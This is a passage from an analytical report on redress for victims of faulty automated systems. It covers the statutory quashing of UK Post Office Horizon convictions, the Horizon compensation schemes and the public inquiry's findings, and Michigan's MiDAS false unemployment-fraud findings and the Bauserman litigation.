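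Tracing the convictions took a long time, and by September 2024 fewer than one in six victims had received a letter confirming that theirs had been quashed (James, 2024, *Fewer than one in six subpostmasters have had quashed convictions confirmed*). The Post Office and the CPS had supplied 944 names, 40 of them with too little information to trace a conviction. Officials compared police, court, tax and Post Office records, which often disagreed.

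Alex Davies-Jones, the minister for victims, told MPs in January 2026 that the ministry had assessed all but one of 1,002 cases and written to 574 of the 611 people it had identified. It had no confirmed address for some of the others. The ministry had at first wrongly left out about 30 people, which she called an error rate of 3%, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2026). Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, had calculated 5% by dividing the errors by the 611 successful cases.

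Glenys Eaton was not on the original list and came forward herself in January 2025, according to the summary in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Victims and Tackling Violence Against Women* (2026). The ministry did not accept until November that her convictions had been quashed, although the Act had quashed them almost 18 months earlier. The Act applies whether or not the ministry has identified a person, so the ministry can never make a final decision that someone is not covered, since new evidence might show that the Act cleared them in 2024. There is no deadline for coming forward.

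Scottish officials had far fewer cases to check. They assessed 100, identified 64 quashed convictions, and deleted one penalty that had been given instead of prosecution. The Scottish Government's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Act 2024 implementation* reports that officials notified 62 of the 65 people affected and could not trace the other three.

### The objection to quashing by statute

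In Britain, courts decide whether a person is guilty, and Parliament makes the general rules. The Solicitors Journal's *The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Bill will do little to salvage* called the legislation quashing the Horizon convictions an unprecedented constitutional shift because it overturned the courts' decisions directly. If Parliament can clear a sympathetic group this way, a later majority might do the same for its political allies.

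The government replied that the law was "wholly exceptional", responded to a miscarriage of justice on an unparalleled scale, and set no constitutional precedent. It had also written the conditions for quashing convictions so that officials could apply them without using judgment. Otherwise, they would in effect have been overruling judges case by case.

But simple conditions made it more likely that the law would clear some guilty people. A manager filmed stealing cash from a branch that used Horizon would qualify. In the *Hamilton* appeals, the court upheld three of 42 convictions, or 7%, and the same share of the 611 people would be roughly 44. The real share could well be higher, because the CCRC had referred the cases it thought most likely to succeed.

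Kevin Hollinrake, the minister who announced the plan in January 2024, acknowledged this risk. As a safeguard, the government required people to sign a statement that they had not committed the crime before they could receive compensation, and anyone who lied could face prosecution for fraud. This gives public money some protection, but a guilty person who never claims still has a clean record.

The argument therefore depends on how many wrongful acquittals are acceptable to avoid leaving several hundred probably innocent people convicted for years, some until they die. Forty-four undeserved acquittals seem acceptable, especially as most of the sentences were long over. A narrower law, limited to cases that depended on Horizon, would have reduced the number, but someone would have had to read every file, and many were incomplete.

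The promise that the Act set no precedent has held so far. But Davies-Jones told MPs that the courts had overturned more than 100 Horizon convictions before Parliament stepped in, and that a similar number of overturned convictions might justify another law.

### The people left out

The ministry found 19 people who were excluded because their only relevant convictions had already been before the Court of Appeal. The exclusion respects the judges who examined those cases, but it also covers people who never had a full hearing, because a single judge's refusal of permission to appeal is enough. Of two managers convicted on identical evidence, one who appealed in 2008 and lost would therefore keep her conviction, while one who did not appeal would be cleared. The excluded manager could still ask the CCRC to refer her case for another appeal. In Scotland, both would be cleared.

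The Act also leaves out convictions in cases brought by other prosecutors. *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (Computer Weekly, July 2026) reports that the Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud with the Post Office's support, and that the department has been criticised for reviewing these cases slowly. Any of these cases that depended on Horizon is as doubtful as one the Post Office brought, because the accuracy of the figures doesn't depend on who prosecuted.

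Before Horizon, some branches used an accounting program called Capture. By January 2026 the CCRC was examining 35 Capture cases, and no court had overturned a Capture conviction. The head of the CCRC suggested that Parliament should consider extending the law to these cases. Davies-Jones refused because there were too few of them and no appeal had succeeded, and preferred to leave them to the CCRC.

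That reasoning puts Capture users at a disadvantage. Horizon's victims could rely on Fraser's findings, which came from a trial with two experts and thousands of technical documents. The Capture cases are older, so evidence is harder to find and applicants are more likely to die before a decision. The committee has raised the same fear, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Criminal Cases Review Commission* (2026). In October 2026, *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026) reported that an investigation had been announced into software that branches used before Horizon. If the investigation establishes how Capture failed, it could give appellants the kind of general evidence that Fraser gave Horizon's victims.

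### What a quashed conviction restores

Quashing a conviction is a form of restitution, and legally a fairly complete one. The court replaces the record of conviction, and the authorities amend the person's criminal record. The UK Act treats the person as if a court had quashed the conviction on appeal, and police must also delete cautions for the same offences. The person can again qualify for jobs and visas that require a clean record, and can claim compensation.

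Quashing a conviction could not undo a sentence already served, and 16 of the 65 Scottish cases had led to custody. When the Act passed, the UK government's *Post Office (Horizon) convictions quashed* (2024) acknowledged that postmasters had lost homes, livelihoods and reputations, and that some had lost their lives. For those who had died, officials could only notify their representatives or another suitable person.

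The two routes also differ in how well they restore a reputation. The people in *Hamilton* have a judgment that describes their cases and condemns the prosecutor, while someone cleared by statute has only a letter confirming that she met the conditions. Because the same conditions may have cleared some thieves, a suspicious neighbour can still doubt her innocence. An optional hearing before a judge would have helped, though it would have taken up court time and most people would probably have declined it.

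### Changing the rule on computer evidence

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on the presumption that computers work properly. The *Hamilton* judgment does not settle how to change this presumption, because the Post Office had broken its existing duty to disclose problems with Horizon. *Abuse at the Post Office*, an article from Middle Temple, one of the barristers' professional bodies, concluded from the case that nobody should assume computer records are always accurate.

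Requiring proof for every record would bring back the burden that Parliament removed in 2000. A lighter reform would make prosecutors hand over error reports and test results whenever a case depends on the output of a complex system. This would have helped many of the defendants in *Hamilton*, but it would have done little for a manager affected by the Dalmellington bug in 2012, because neither Fujitsu nor the Post Office yet knew about the bug.

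A stronger rule would require independent evidence that a loss had occurred, such as a bank deposit, a witness or a cash delivery that did not match the amount sent. The Court of Appeal used the absence of such evidence to identify the unsafe Horizon cases. Prosecutors could apply the same test before bringing charges, though some thieves would escape because a correct computer record was the only evidence against them.

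## The Post Office Horizon payment schemes

By October 2026 the British government had paid more than £1.7 billion to people whom the Post Office had wrongly held responsible for Horizon shortfalls. Most were never prosecuted but had covered false shortfalls with their own money, and many later lost their branches. Four compensation schemes opened between 2020 and 2024, each for victims whom the earlier arrangements had left out or underpaid. All four let claimants choose between a fixed sum and an individual assessment.

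### The 2019 settlement and what grew out of it

In December 2019 the Post Office settled the lawsuit by 555 managers for £57.75 million. Legal and funding costs took about four-fifths of it. Computer Weekly reported that the claimants were left with about £11 million, which comes to roughly £20,000 each. Most of them had paid the Post Office more than that to cover shortfalls.

The settlement ended all their claims, except that managers with convictions could still sue for malicious prosecution if a court quashed the conviction, according to the first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025). The parties also recognised that other managers had paid for false shortfalls without suing. The Post Office opened the Horizon Shortfall Scheme for them in May 2020.

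Only managers who had stayed out of the lawsuit could apply for compensation, which left the claimants who had proved Horizon unreliable worse off. Sir Alan Bates, who had led the lawsuit, and other claimants campaigned for equal treatment. In March 2022 the government agreed to pay them compensation similar to that of other managers, and it opened a scheme for them a year later.

Separate schemes covered people who had been convicted. The government announced interim payments of up to £100,000 in July 2021, three months after the Court of Appeal quashed 39 people's convictions. It added another scheme in July 2024 for people cleared by the two Acts. In June 2025 it took over the older scheme from the Post Office and merged the two.

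The table gives the number of settled claims from *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026).

| Scheme | Who belongs in it | Fixed sum | Claims settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Shortfall Scheme | People who had a contract with the Post Office and a Horizon shortfall, and were not in the lawsuit | £75,000 | 12,260 of 14,609 |
| Group Litigation Order scheme | The 492 members of the lawsuit without convictions | £75,000 | 457 of 486 |
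| Overturned Convictions scheme (closed June 2025) | People whose convictions the courts had quashed | £600,000 | Open claims moved to the scheme below |
| Horizon Convictions Redress Scheme | People cleared by the 2024 Acts and, since June 2025, by the courts | £600,000 | 505 of 535 |

*Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) mistakenly describes the shortfall scheme as the one for people with quashed convictions. The difference between the schemes matters most to managers whom the Post Office prosecuted but a court acquitted. They went through an investigation and often a trial, but because they have no conviction to quash, their fixed sum is one-eighth of what a manager with a quashed conviction can take. They can ask for an individual assessment instead. About 50 people in this position had applied to the shortfall scheme by September 2024.

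### One claim through the shortfall scheme

Suppose a manager paid the Post Office £12,000 between 2008 and 2010 to cover false shortfalls. She then had to give up the branch, which cost her £90,000 in income.

She applies by form in June 2020. The Post Office wanted people to manage without lawyers, so it paid nothing towards legal help until it had made an offer. But it did not publish proper guidance on consequential loss until late September, four months after the scheme opened and two months before it was due to close. Without it, she might easily claim the £12,000 and never mention the lost income.

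Post Office staff check that the applicant had a contract and look for the shortfall in the Post Office's records. If they decide she isn't eligible, she has no one independent to complain to. Otherwise, a lawyer at Herbert Smith Freehills, the firm that advised the Post Office on the scheme, puts a value on each of her losses. A panel of a senior lawyer, an accountancy expert and a retail expert then recommends a sum. The Post Office has never offered less than a panel recommended.

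The panels were meant to believe claimants unless there was evidence against them. It is less clear how they were meant to value a loss. The Post Office's barrister told the inquiry in 2022 that panels could depart from ordinary legal principles where fairness required it. Thomas Cooper, who had represented the government on the Post Office's board, later testified that awards were meant to match what a court would give.

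The claimant would have waited until at least March 2021 for an offer. The Post Office had expected a few hundred claims but had received 2,523 by November 2020. It could not afford to pay them, and the decision that the government would pay instead took months.

A claimant who rejects the offer can ask for a good faith meeting, then an escalation meeting and then mediation. After that, a small claim goes to the county court and a larger one to arbitration. By the end of May 2024, the Post Office had held 176 good faith meetings, 53 of which led to a settlement, and five mediations had succeeded. No case had reached arbitration by November 2024. A claimant who went to arbitration would apparently have had to pay half the arbitrator's fee as well as her own lawyer. Simon Recaldin, who ran the Post Office's compensation unit, agreed at the inquiry that the procedure was far too slow.

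Since May 2025, a claimant who disputes the Post Office's offer has been able to appeal to the government's business department rather than to the Post Office. Officials assess the claim afresh. If they and the claimant cannot agree on a sum, an independent panel can decide, and the claimant or her lawyer may address it for up to an hour. A senior lawyer can then correct serious errors in the panel's decision. The department pays the claimant's legal costs according to a tariff, and she cannot end up with less than the Post Office offered.

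By the end of July 2026, 527 appeals had passed the eligibility check, but only 120 were complete and 26 had settled. The department made a first offer within 40 working days in 88% of cases, against a target of 90%. However, it starts counting only when it has all the papers, so the 40 days exclude the months that claimants may spend getting medical or accounting reports.

### The £75,000 offer

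The government extended the £75,000 fixed sum to the shortfall scheme in 2024, largely so that managers outside the lawsuit would have the same option as those in it. By then most people who had received an offer had already settled, 1,800 of them for less than £75,000. The Post Office started topping these awards up to £75,000 in August 2024 and had paid the extra money to 1,677 of the managers by March 2025.

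The top-ups had cost about £120 million by July 2026, or around £67,000 each if all 1,800 managers had received one, so the original awards must have averaged about £8,000 or less. Some managers had probably lost little, since shortfalls could be as small as tens of pounds. Others had probably claimed too little because they had no lawyer or guidance. An analysis for the Post Office in 2023 found that claimants who had lawyers when they applied received higher offers on average. This fits the idea that managers without lawyers claimed too little, but people with large losses are also more likely to hire a lawyer.

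The fixed sum also brought in many new claimants. In the last three months of 2024, the Post Office wrote to 18,528 current and former managers who had not applied. By July 2026, about 10,000 more eligible claims had arrived, more than one for every two letters. The letters about missing pension credits had produced one correction for every 30 sent. The Post Office's letter named a large sum, though, and a television drama had made the scandal famous.

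More than 9,300 people had taken the fixed sum by the end of July 2026. The fixed sums and top-ups together accounted for four-fifths of the money paid by the shortfall scheme.

Until October 2025, claimants who chose assessment could not return to the fixed sum. Suppose the manager in the example has an even chance of proving that the shortfalls cost her the branch. An assessment would give her either £102,000 or £12,000, an average of £57,000, so the fixed £75,000 is the better choice. Claimants can now return to the fixed sum within three months of their first assessed offer. She would therefore get either £102,000 or £75,000, an average of £88,500, which makes assessment the better choice. The new rule is fairer to people with large losses and weak evidence, but it also gives almost everyone a reason to try an assessment, which is why the Dutch finance ministry chose the opposite rule.

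Tax Policy Associates (2024), a British think tank, accused the Post Office of pushing managers to accept a fixed £75,000 without legal advice, which would hurt those with serious losses most. In the group litigation scheme, where the government pays for lawyers, only 158 of the 457 people who had settled by July 2026 had taken the fixed sum. The others received an average of nearly £750,000, though interim payments to people who have not yet settled inflate that figure slightly. Managers who joined a lawsuit probably had heavier losses than most, so legal advice would not have won such sums for everyone.

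The government pays the victims' lawyers according to a tariff in both the group litigation scheme and shortfall appeals, so legal fees no longer come out of the victims' money as they did in 2019.

### What the public inquiry found

Sir Wyn Williams, a former judge, chairs the public inquiry. He published the first volume of his report in July 2025, ahead of the rest, because he wanted the victims' suffering to come first. He had more than 200 witness statements about that suffering and heard 74 of the witnesses in person. The volume describes 17 cases in detail. The Post Office did not challenge this evidence and Williams did not ask for medical records, so the accounts show how victims understood what had happened to them.

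The Post Office gave the inquiry details of 13 people whose families believed they had taken their own lives because of false shortfalls. Six were former managers. Williams could not make a definite finding about the cause but did not rule out a connection in any of the 13 cases, and thought there might be other unreported deaths. At least 59 witnesses had considered suicide, and ten of them had attempted it.

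Martin Griffiths ran a branch in Ellesmere Port, where the alleged shortfalls may have reached £102,000. His parents gave all their savings, about £62,000, towards the repayments. The Post Office gave him notice in July 2013, and he took his own life that autumn.

Claimants also told Williams that the compensation process had harmed them through delay, lack of information and offers they thought too low. Some of the delay happened because nobody had decided whether to fund late claims. Managers who applied after the deadline, which the Post Office had extended from August to November 2020, did not learn until October 2022 that there would be money for them. Complex claims also moved slowly, and 224 of those submitted by the deadline were still open in September 2024.

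According to the inquiry's report, a "significant percentage" of the managers who had died since the inquiry began had not received full compensation. The Post Office Project's *Inquiry Report 1* (2025), an analysis by academics who study the scandal, describes this passage as the one that best conveys the heartbreak in the inquiry's report.

The schemes also treated similar people differently. Payments from the shortfall scheme were taxable for about three years, while those to people who had joined the lawsuit were exempt. In June 2023, the government announced top-ups to cover the tax.

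Lorna Gratton, who succeeded Cooper on the Post Office's board, told the inquiry that Herbert Smith Freehills had been "legalistic". She said the firm seemed in some cases to aim for the lowest offer within the range it considered fair, and that it argued unnecessarily over small sums. Williams found much of her evidence persuasive.

### How the government responded

Williams made 19 recommendations. Ministers told Parliament that they had accepted all but one of the 18 that concerned Horizon compensation, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a site that republishes parliamentary records. The Department for Business and Trade's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025) shows that the government accepted some of these with changes.

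| Recommendation | Government response, October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Define "full and fair" compensation as what a court would award at the top of the usual range, or more if fairness requires it | Accepted |
| Pay for legal advice before claimants choose between the fixed sum and assessment | "Broadly" accepted, but with funding only for people who want to appeal after taking the fixed sum |
| Let claimants go back to the fixed sum | Accepted with immediate effect |
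| Consider letting people who took the fixed sum ask for permission to appeal | Accepted, with the criteria still to be decided |
| Close the old dispute procedure to new cases | Rejected, because claimants should be able to choose their route |
| Close the shortfall scheme to new claims on 27 November 2025 | Moved to 31 January 2026 |
| Set up a permanent public body to run compensation schemes | "Acknowledged", with a statement promised by summer 2026 |

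Williams recommended that claimants have legal advice "prior to choosing", but under the government's version the department pays for it only once they have chosen. The department argued that lawyers could not take on thousands of clients in the few months before the scheme closed, and that its version would also help people who had already settled. Both points are reasonable, but a manager who doesn't know that she could have claimed for lost income has no reason to ask for an appeal. The department also set up a service to explain the options, which may partly solve this if claimants use it before they decide.

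The permanent body would matter most to victims of future scandals. In 2020 the Post Office had to work out eligibility, evidence, funding and appeals while claims were arriving, and the rules for appeals took five years. An existing body could have started with all of these in place, and claimants would not have had to apply to the organisation that had accused them.

Williams plans to address responsibility for the scandal in later volumes. In July 2026 the first volume was still the main item on the home page of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry.

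### Family members

Only people with a Post Office contract are eligible for the shortfall scheme. This excludes managers' husbands, wives and children. It also excludes managers' employees, some of whom were suspected or dismissed over false shortfalls.

The inquiry's cases include the daughter of Lee Castleton, a manager whom the Post Office sued. She was eight when the accusations began. At secondary school, other children bullied and assaulted her because they thought her father was a thief. She later developed anorexia and had to interrupt her university course. The Griffiths case raises a different problem, because the parents' loss was financial.

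Williams recommended compensation for close relatives who had themselves suffered "serious adverse consequences". The government agreed to set up a scheme, but only for relatives with personal injuries, including mental ones. Castleton's daughter should qualify under that definition, but parents who lost their savings might not unless they had also become ill. The official payment data for July 2026 do not list a family scheme among those in operation.

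### The position in autumn 2026

By the end of July 2026, the schemes had paid £1.666 billion to more than 13,300 people, and about 85% of claims had settled. Lloyd reported in October that 87% had settled and that wrongly prosecuted managers had until the summer of 2027 to apply.

That deadline could exclude many people. The Acts cleared nearly 700 people, but the convictions scheme had received only 540 initial claims by July. Some of those came from people the courts had cleared, so at least 147 people cleared by the Acts had not applied. They may include people officials have not traced, people who want nothing more to do with the authorities, and guilty people unwilling to sign the statement of innocence. Claims by the families of people who have died may also take longer.

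The group litigation scheme is nearly finished. McDougall, the minister responsible, announced its closure in *Group Litigation Order and Post Office Process Review Schemes* (2026). Applications were due by 31 July and the scheme will close at the end of the year, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Small Business and Economic Transformation* (2026). Six of the 492 eligible people had not submitted a full claim by the deadline.

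The shortfall scheme has the most work left. Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* reported in June that the Business and Trade Committee wanted ministers to do whatever it took to clear the remaining claims by the end of 2026. The scheme settled 488 claims in July and had 2,349 still open at the end of the month. At that rate, it would settle about 2,440 in the remaining five months of the year.

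This would be just enough if no more claims were coming, but the Post Office was still checking forms from the rush before the January deadline, and it accepted another 413 claims in July. The July settlement figure also includes some older claims that officials had not previously counted as settled. The committee's target therefore looks out of reach unless the checks are nearly complete.

### Was the process adversarial?

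Hyde, who has written a book about the scandal, argues that victims have faced a slow and adversarial process that prolonged their suffering. He partly blames the Post Office's lawyers, but mainly the Post Office's approach. He adds that settlements lost much of their value to legal costs and litigation funders, which is true of the 2019 settlement but not of the schemes that followed.

The Post Office says in *Horizon Shortfall Scheme* that it is taking "determined action" to pay full and fair compensation. When its chair, Nigel Railton, announced the scheme's closing date, he said the Post Office had made progress but had more work to do. Payments sped up. Asian Trader (2026) reported that the scheme had paid out £863 million by the time it closed to new claims, nearly £548 million of it in 2025. McDougall said the group litigation scheme would give full and fair redress to the people who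 uncovered the scandal, and that nearly 90% of claims had been settled by April 2026.

These figures are good evidence against the charge of slowness, at least since 2024. They don't show much about whether the process was adversarial, because most of the increase came from fixed sums, which leave almost nothing to argue about. The contested claims are a better test, and the evidence on them supports Hyde. Gratton testified as a member of the Post Office's own board, and some complex claims had been open for nearly four years. Bates had reached a settlement by November 2025, almost six years after the High Court's ruling on Horizon. Black Country Radio's *Post Office agrees fresh extension to scandal-hit Fujitsu Horizon deal* reported that it was a seven-figure sum, possibly between £4 million and £5 million.

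Hyde is also right to look beyond the lawyers, since a law firm can only offer what its client approves. A committee of Post Office staff reviewed the exceptional cases, and the business department could approve or refuse the proposed approach to those cases. Ministers therefore share responsibility for low offers in the largest claims.

### Fujitsu's contribution

Taxpayers have funded the compensation because the Post Office could not. Fujitsu has acknowledged a "moral obligation" to contribute, but had not agreed a figure with the government by November 2025. In 2026 Fujitsu said the discussions were still ongoing, in a statement quoted by DIGIT. In June the committee urged it to make an interim payment "immediately". Headlines collected by NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News* suggest that the contribution was still outstanding in November.

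Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, told Computer Weekly that negotiations should start from an equal split. Half of the compensation paid by October 2026 would be about £850 million. The Post Office is still paying Fujitsu because it extended the Horizon contract to March 2027 while it looks for another supplier.

The negotiations with Fujitsu should not affect what victims receive, since the government has already committed to paying them, but will determine how much of the cost taxpayers recover. The government could reasonably wait for the inquiry's findings on responsibility before settling Fujitsu's final share, but it could accept an interim payment and still adjust the amount later.

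## Michigan's automated fraud findings against unemployed workers

From October 2013 to August 2015, the US state of Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to find and penalise unemployment benefit fraud. In most cases no official checked the result. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency later reversed nearly 44,000 fraud findings and refunded $20.8 million. Anyone who wanted compensation for further losses had to sue, and a six-month deadline excluded many victims. The few thousand who qualified were due to receive their money in early 2024, more than ten years after the first findings.

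### How a mismatch became a fraud penalty

MiDAS compared the records of claimants and employers and flagged people whose records suggested fraud. The exact process isn't public, but Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reconstructs it from court documents and interviews with lawyers. The system sent a questionnaire to the claimant's account on the benefits website and gave them 10 days to reply. The claimant then received a letter saying that the agency was charging them with fraud. After a 30-day appeal period, the agency began seizing wages and tax refunds.

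Many claimants had no reason to check the account, because the agency also used MiDAS to search for fraud in benefits it had paid as long ago as 2007. Teddy Broe, later a plaintiff, missed his notices because he had a job again and had stopped logging in. Replying did not always help either. Grant Bauserman had received one payment in 2014 for work he did in 2013. He and his former employer both told the agency that he had not worked there while he was claiming benefits, but the agency still demanded $19,910, according to the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2019).

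Some findings came from the same averaging error as Robodebt's, but over a quarter instead of a year. Kevin Grifka, an electrician, earned $9,407.13 in one quarter before he was laid off, according to Bridge Magazine. A lawsuit said the system spread this over all 13 weeks, including those after his layoff, at about $724 a week. Other findings came from treating innocent answers as admissions of fraud. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer for the claimants, said that one form asked people why they thought they were entitled to benefits, and that anyone who ticked "I needed the money" automatically counted as a fraudster.

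Michigan's penalty for fraud was four times the overpayment, so someone overpaid by $100 owed $500 before interest. Nancy DeRocco's alleged overpayment of about $3,000 grew to more than $14,000. The state could take up to a quarter of a person's wages to collect the debt. The fund that held these penalties and interest grew from about $3 million in 2011 to $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and the legislature used $10 million of it to help balance the state budget.

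About 7% of the cases went through an appeal. The state's auditor found that only 8% of the computer-made findings were upheld on appeal, according to The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan's jobless benefits program*.

### The review behind the 93% figure

At first the agency argued that state law barred it from re-examining cases more than a year old. The US Department of Labor disagreed (Michigan Public, 2016), and WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases* (2016) reported that $100 million in federal funding was at risk. The agency then reviewed 22,427 cases under the department's oversight and overturned 93% of them, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016).

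The 93% error rate that people often quote for the whole system comes from only the first batch of reviewed cases. Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman who had pressed for the review, called on the state to reopen more than 30,000 other cases, and the agency finished reviewing them in August 2017. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the final totals.

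| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First batch, completed in 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| All cases decided by computer alone, including the first batch | 40,195 | 85% |
| Cases flagged by computer, then referred to staff | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% |

If the second row includes the whole first batch, the agency reversed about 75% of the remaining computer-decided cases. That is still terrible, but 85% is the more representative figure for the automated findings.

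Neither percentage measures the share of people who owed nothing. Fraud requires intent, and the agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to deceive anyone. Reversal removed the fourfold penalty, but some of these people may still have owed the overpayment.

The commonly cited number of victims is also doubtful. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) reports that the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people, but in early 2017 the agency gave that number as the total it had accused, rightly or wrongly. Its final count of the accused was 49,910. If the 70% reversal rate was the same for people as for cases, the agency wrongly accused about 35,000 people.

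Cases that staff had handled were reversed less often, which suggests that human involvement helped, though the agency may have referred a different sort of case to them. But staff involvement was not enough to catch the averaging error, and staff checks offer little protection if staff rely on the same faulty method. Partway through the review of these cases, the agency attributed 72% of its reversals to averaged wages (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017).

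The agency reversed these findings unless the employer could supply weekly wages, which employers often failed to do. This moved the burden of proof from the claimant to the agency. The reversals presumably cleared some people who had cheated, much as some people who owed money received Robodebt refunds.

### What the refunds covered and whom the review missed

For most people, a reversal meant that the agency cancelled a debt they had not paid. Nearly 21,000 cases were overturned in the first batch, but only 2,571 people were due a refund, averaging about $2,100. The final refund total of $20.8 million came partly from the penalty fund, according to MIRS's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). House Democrats complained that the total left out late-payment charges and court costs, and a trade union federation called for interest. Legal fees could also take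 much of a refund. Robert Nevins, an equipment operator, won a ruling that the state must return $6,000, but he had paid his lawyer $2,000.

The review left out 4,955 cases that people had already taken through the appeals process, so anyone who had appealed and lost did not get another review, as under the UK's Horizon Act. It also covered only findings made between October 2013 and August 2015. Democrats proposed extending the period to 2007 through 2016, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Michigan Dems say they'll tackle fraud scandal at unemployment agency*.

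Even among cases from the period, hundreds were still unresolved in August 2017. Steve Gray, who ran a legal clinic for unemployed workers, told WDET in *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud* that the agency was contesting requests from people who had never received the notice and had taken more than a year to find out about it. These people had the strongest excuse for missing the appeal deadline.

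In February 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reached an agreement in a federal lawsuit to make permanent the practices it had adopted after it stopped issuing automated findings (*Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases*, 2017). The agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024) describes a later, separate settlement that reimburses people who had to repay pandemic benefits before the agency had resolved their appeals.

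### State immunity and the six-month deadline

People can sue an American state for money only if the state consents or a court recognises an exception. Michigan allows some claims, but at the time a person claiming for property damage had to sue, or give formal notice, within six months of the event behind the claim. If they missed the deadline, immunity barred the claim. Claimants in the Australian and British cases did not face this obstacle.

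Bauserman sued on 9 September 2015 on behalf of everyone in his position. Three weeks later the agency declared his debt void and then returned the money it had seized. The courts took nearly seven years to decide whether he could claim damages.

The courts first had to decide when the six months began. In 2017 the Court of Appeals ruled that they began on the date of the fraud notice. Under that rule, Bauserman's deadline would have been 3 June 2015, 13 days before the agency seized his tax refunds. Broe's would have passed in January 2015, months before he wrote to say that he had not seen the notices.

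The Michigan Supreme Court heard *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* in October 2018 and unanimously reversed that ruling in April 2019. It held that people have no claim for an unfair taking until the state takes something, so the six months run from the first seizure.

This saved Bauserman's and Broe's claims but ended the claim of a third plaintiff, Karl Williams. The agency had started taking money from his wages by May 2014, and although it was still seizing his tax refunds in 2015, the later seizures did not restart the time limit. The rule also excluded everyone whose first seizure came before 9 March 2015. According to the Detroit Free Press article *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*, the class action could previously have covered seizures going back to September 2012.

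The usual reasons for short deadlines have little force in a mass error. Such deadlines let a government investigate while the evidence is fresh and budget for claims, but here the agency already held the records and one investigation could cover every case. The victims, however, needed time to learn that the error had affected others too. In a later Michigan Supreme Court order, Justice Richard Bernstein noted that without an exception for concealment, a claim will always fail if officials hide its grounds for more than six months.

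The agency also argued that immunity protected it because the plaintiffs could have appealed their individual findings. In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court rejected this argument by four votes to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*. It held that people can sue the state for damages for violating the Michigan constitution unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. It found benefit appeals inadequate because the plaintiffs were challenging the use of MiDAS itself.

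Justice David Viviano objected that only the legislature can create a right to damages, and that the majority did not make clear what remedy would be adequate. His first point reflects a real disagreement about the role of courts, but accepting it would have left victims dependent on the legislature to compensate them for what the state had done. Lawyers are still arguing over whether the ruling covers local governments, according to the *Reeves v Wayne County amicus brief* (2025).

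### Who received the $20 million

The state agreed to settle in October 2022, three months after the ruling. A judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, and the Michigan Attorney General promised in *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) that payments would go out in the first quarter of that year.

Only 3,206 of the 8,205 eligible people filed claims, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). Lawyers received about $6.6 million in fees, and about $13.2 million was left for claimants after other costs. That included $8.8 million for economic loss, an average of about $2,700 per claimant, and $4.4 million for hardship such as bankruptcy or eviction. The 969 people who qualified for hardship payments were due an average of $4,131.

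Lord said every member of the class would receive more than the state had seized from them. Some, including Bauserman, had already gotten that money back. The judge called it a "100 percent settlement or better", but only for the people the lawyers could represent under the Supreme Court's deadline.

Eligible people who didn't claim got nothing from the settlement, although the administrator was supposed to post a notice to every known class member. Claimants also had to submit documents (State of Michigan, 2023). The agency must have had records of what it had seized and when, so it could probably have paid at least the economic awards automatically, as Services Australia did in the first Robodebt settlement. In July 2024, 377 potential class members who had come forward still had to return a signed release by 19 August or risk losing their payment (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency,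 *Claimants in Bauserman case against UIA must return signed release*, 2024).

The settlement also did not change earlier rulings. Nakeya Brown travelled from Florida to object after the administrator rejected her claim. The state first seized money from her in April 2015, late enough for her to qualify, but an administrative judge had ruled that she was not entitled to benefits because she had left her job voluntarily, which she denied. The settlement judge sympathised but had no power to reopen the decision.

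### Bankruptcies and lost homes

The agency disclosed that 1,100 people had filed for bankruptcy after false fraud findings, according to the Michigan House Democrats. Some would probably have done so anyway, since losing a job often leads to debt. But DeRocco's case shows how a fraud finding could lead to bankruptcy. When the state began taking a quarter of her pay, she asked it to waive the debt because of hardship. It refused on the grounds that the debt came from fraud. She filed for bankruptcy in October 2015, and the court cut the balance from $11,933.57 to about $3,300.

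The fraud label also mattered in bankruptcy court, where the agency argued that bankruptcy could not cancel its fraud debts, according to a conference paper published by the American Bankruptcy Institute (2016). A false finding could therefore drive someone into bankruptcy and then deny them much of its benefit. DeRocco might not have been able to recover even the reduced sum, because a court could treat payments under the bankruptcy plan as voluntary.

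Cancelling a fraud finding does not undo a bankruptcy it caused. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Jobless Errors Forced Hundreds of Bankruptcies* describes the damage to people's ability to borrow or buy a home as irreversible. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment agency to issue $20.8M refunds*, House Democrats said families had also missed rent and car payments or lost their homes to foreclosure.

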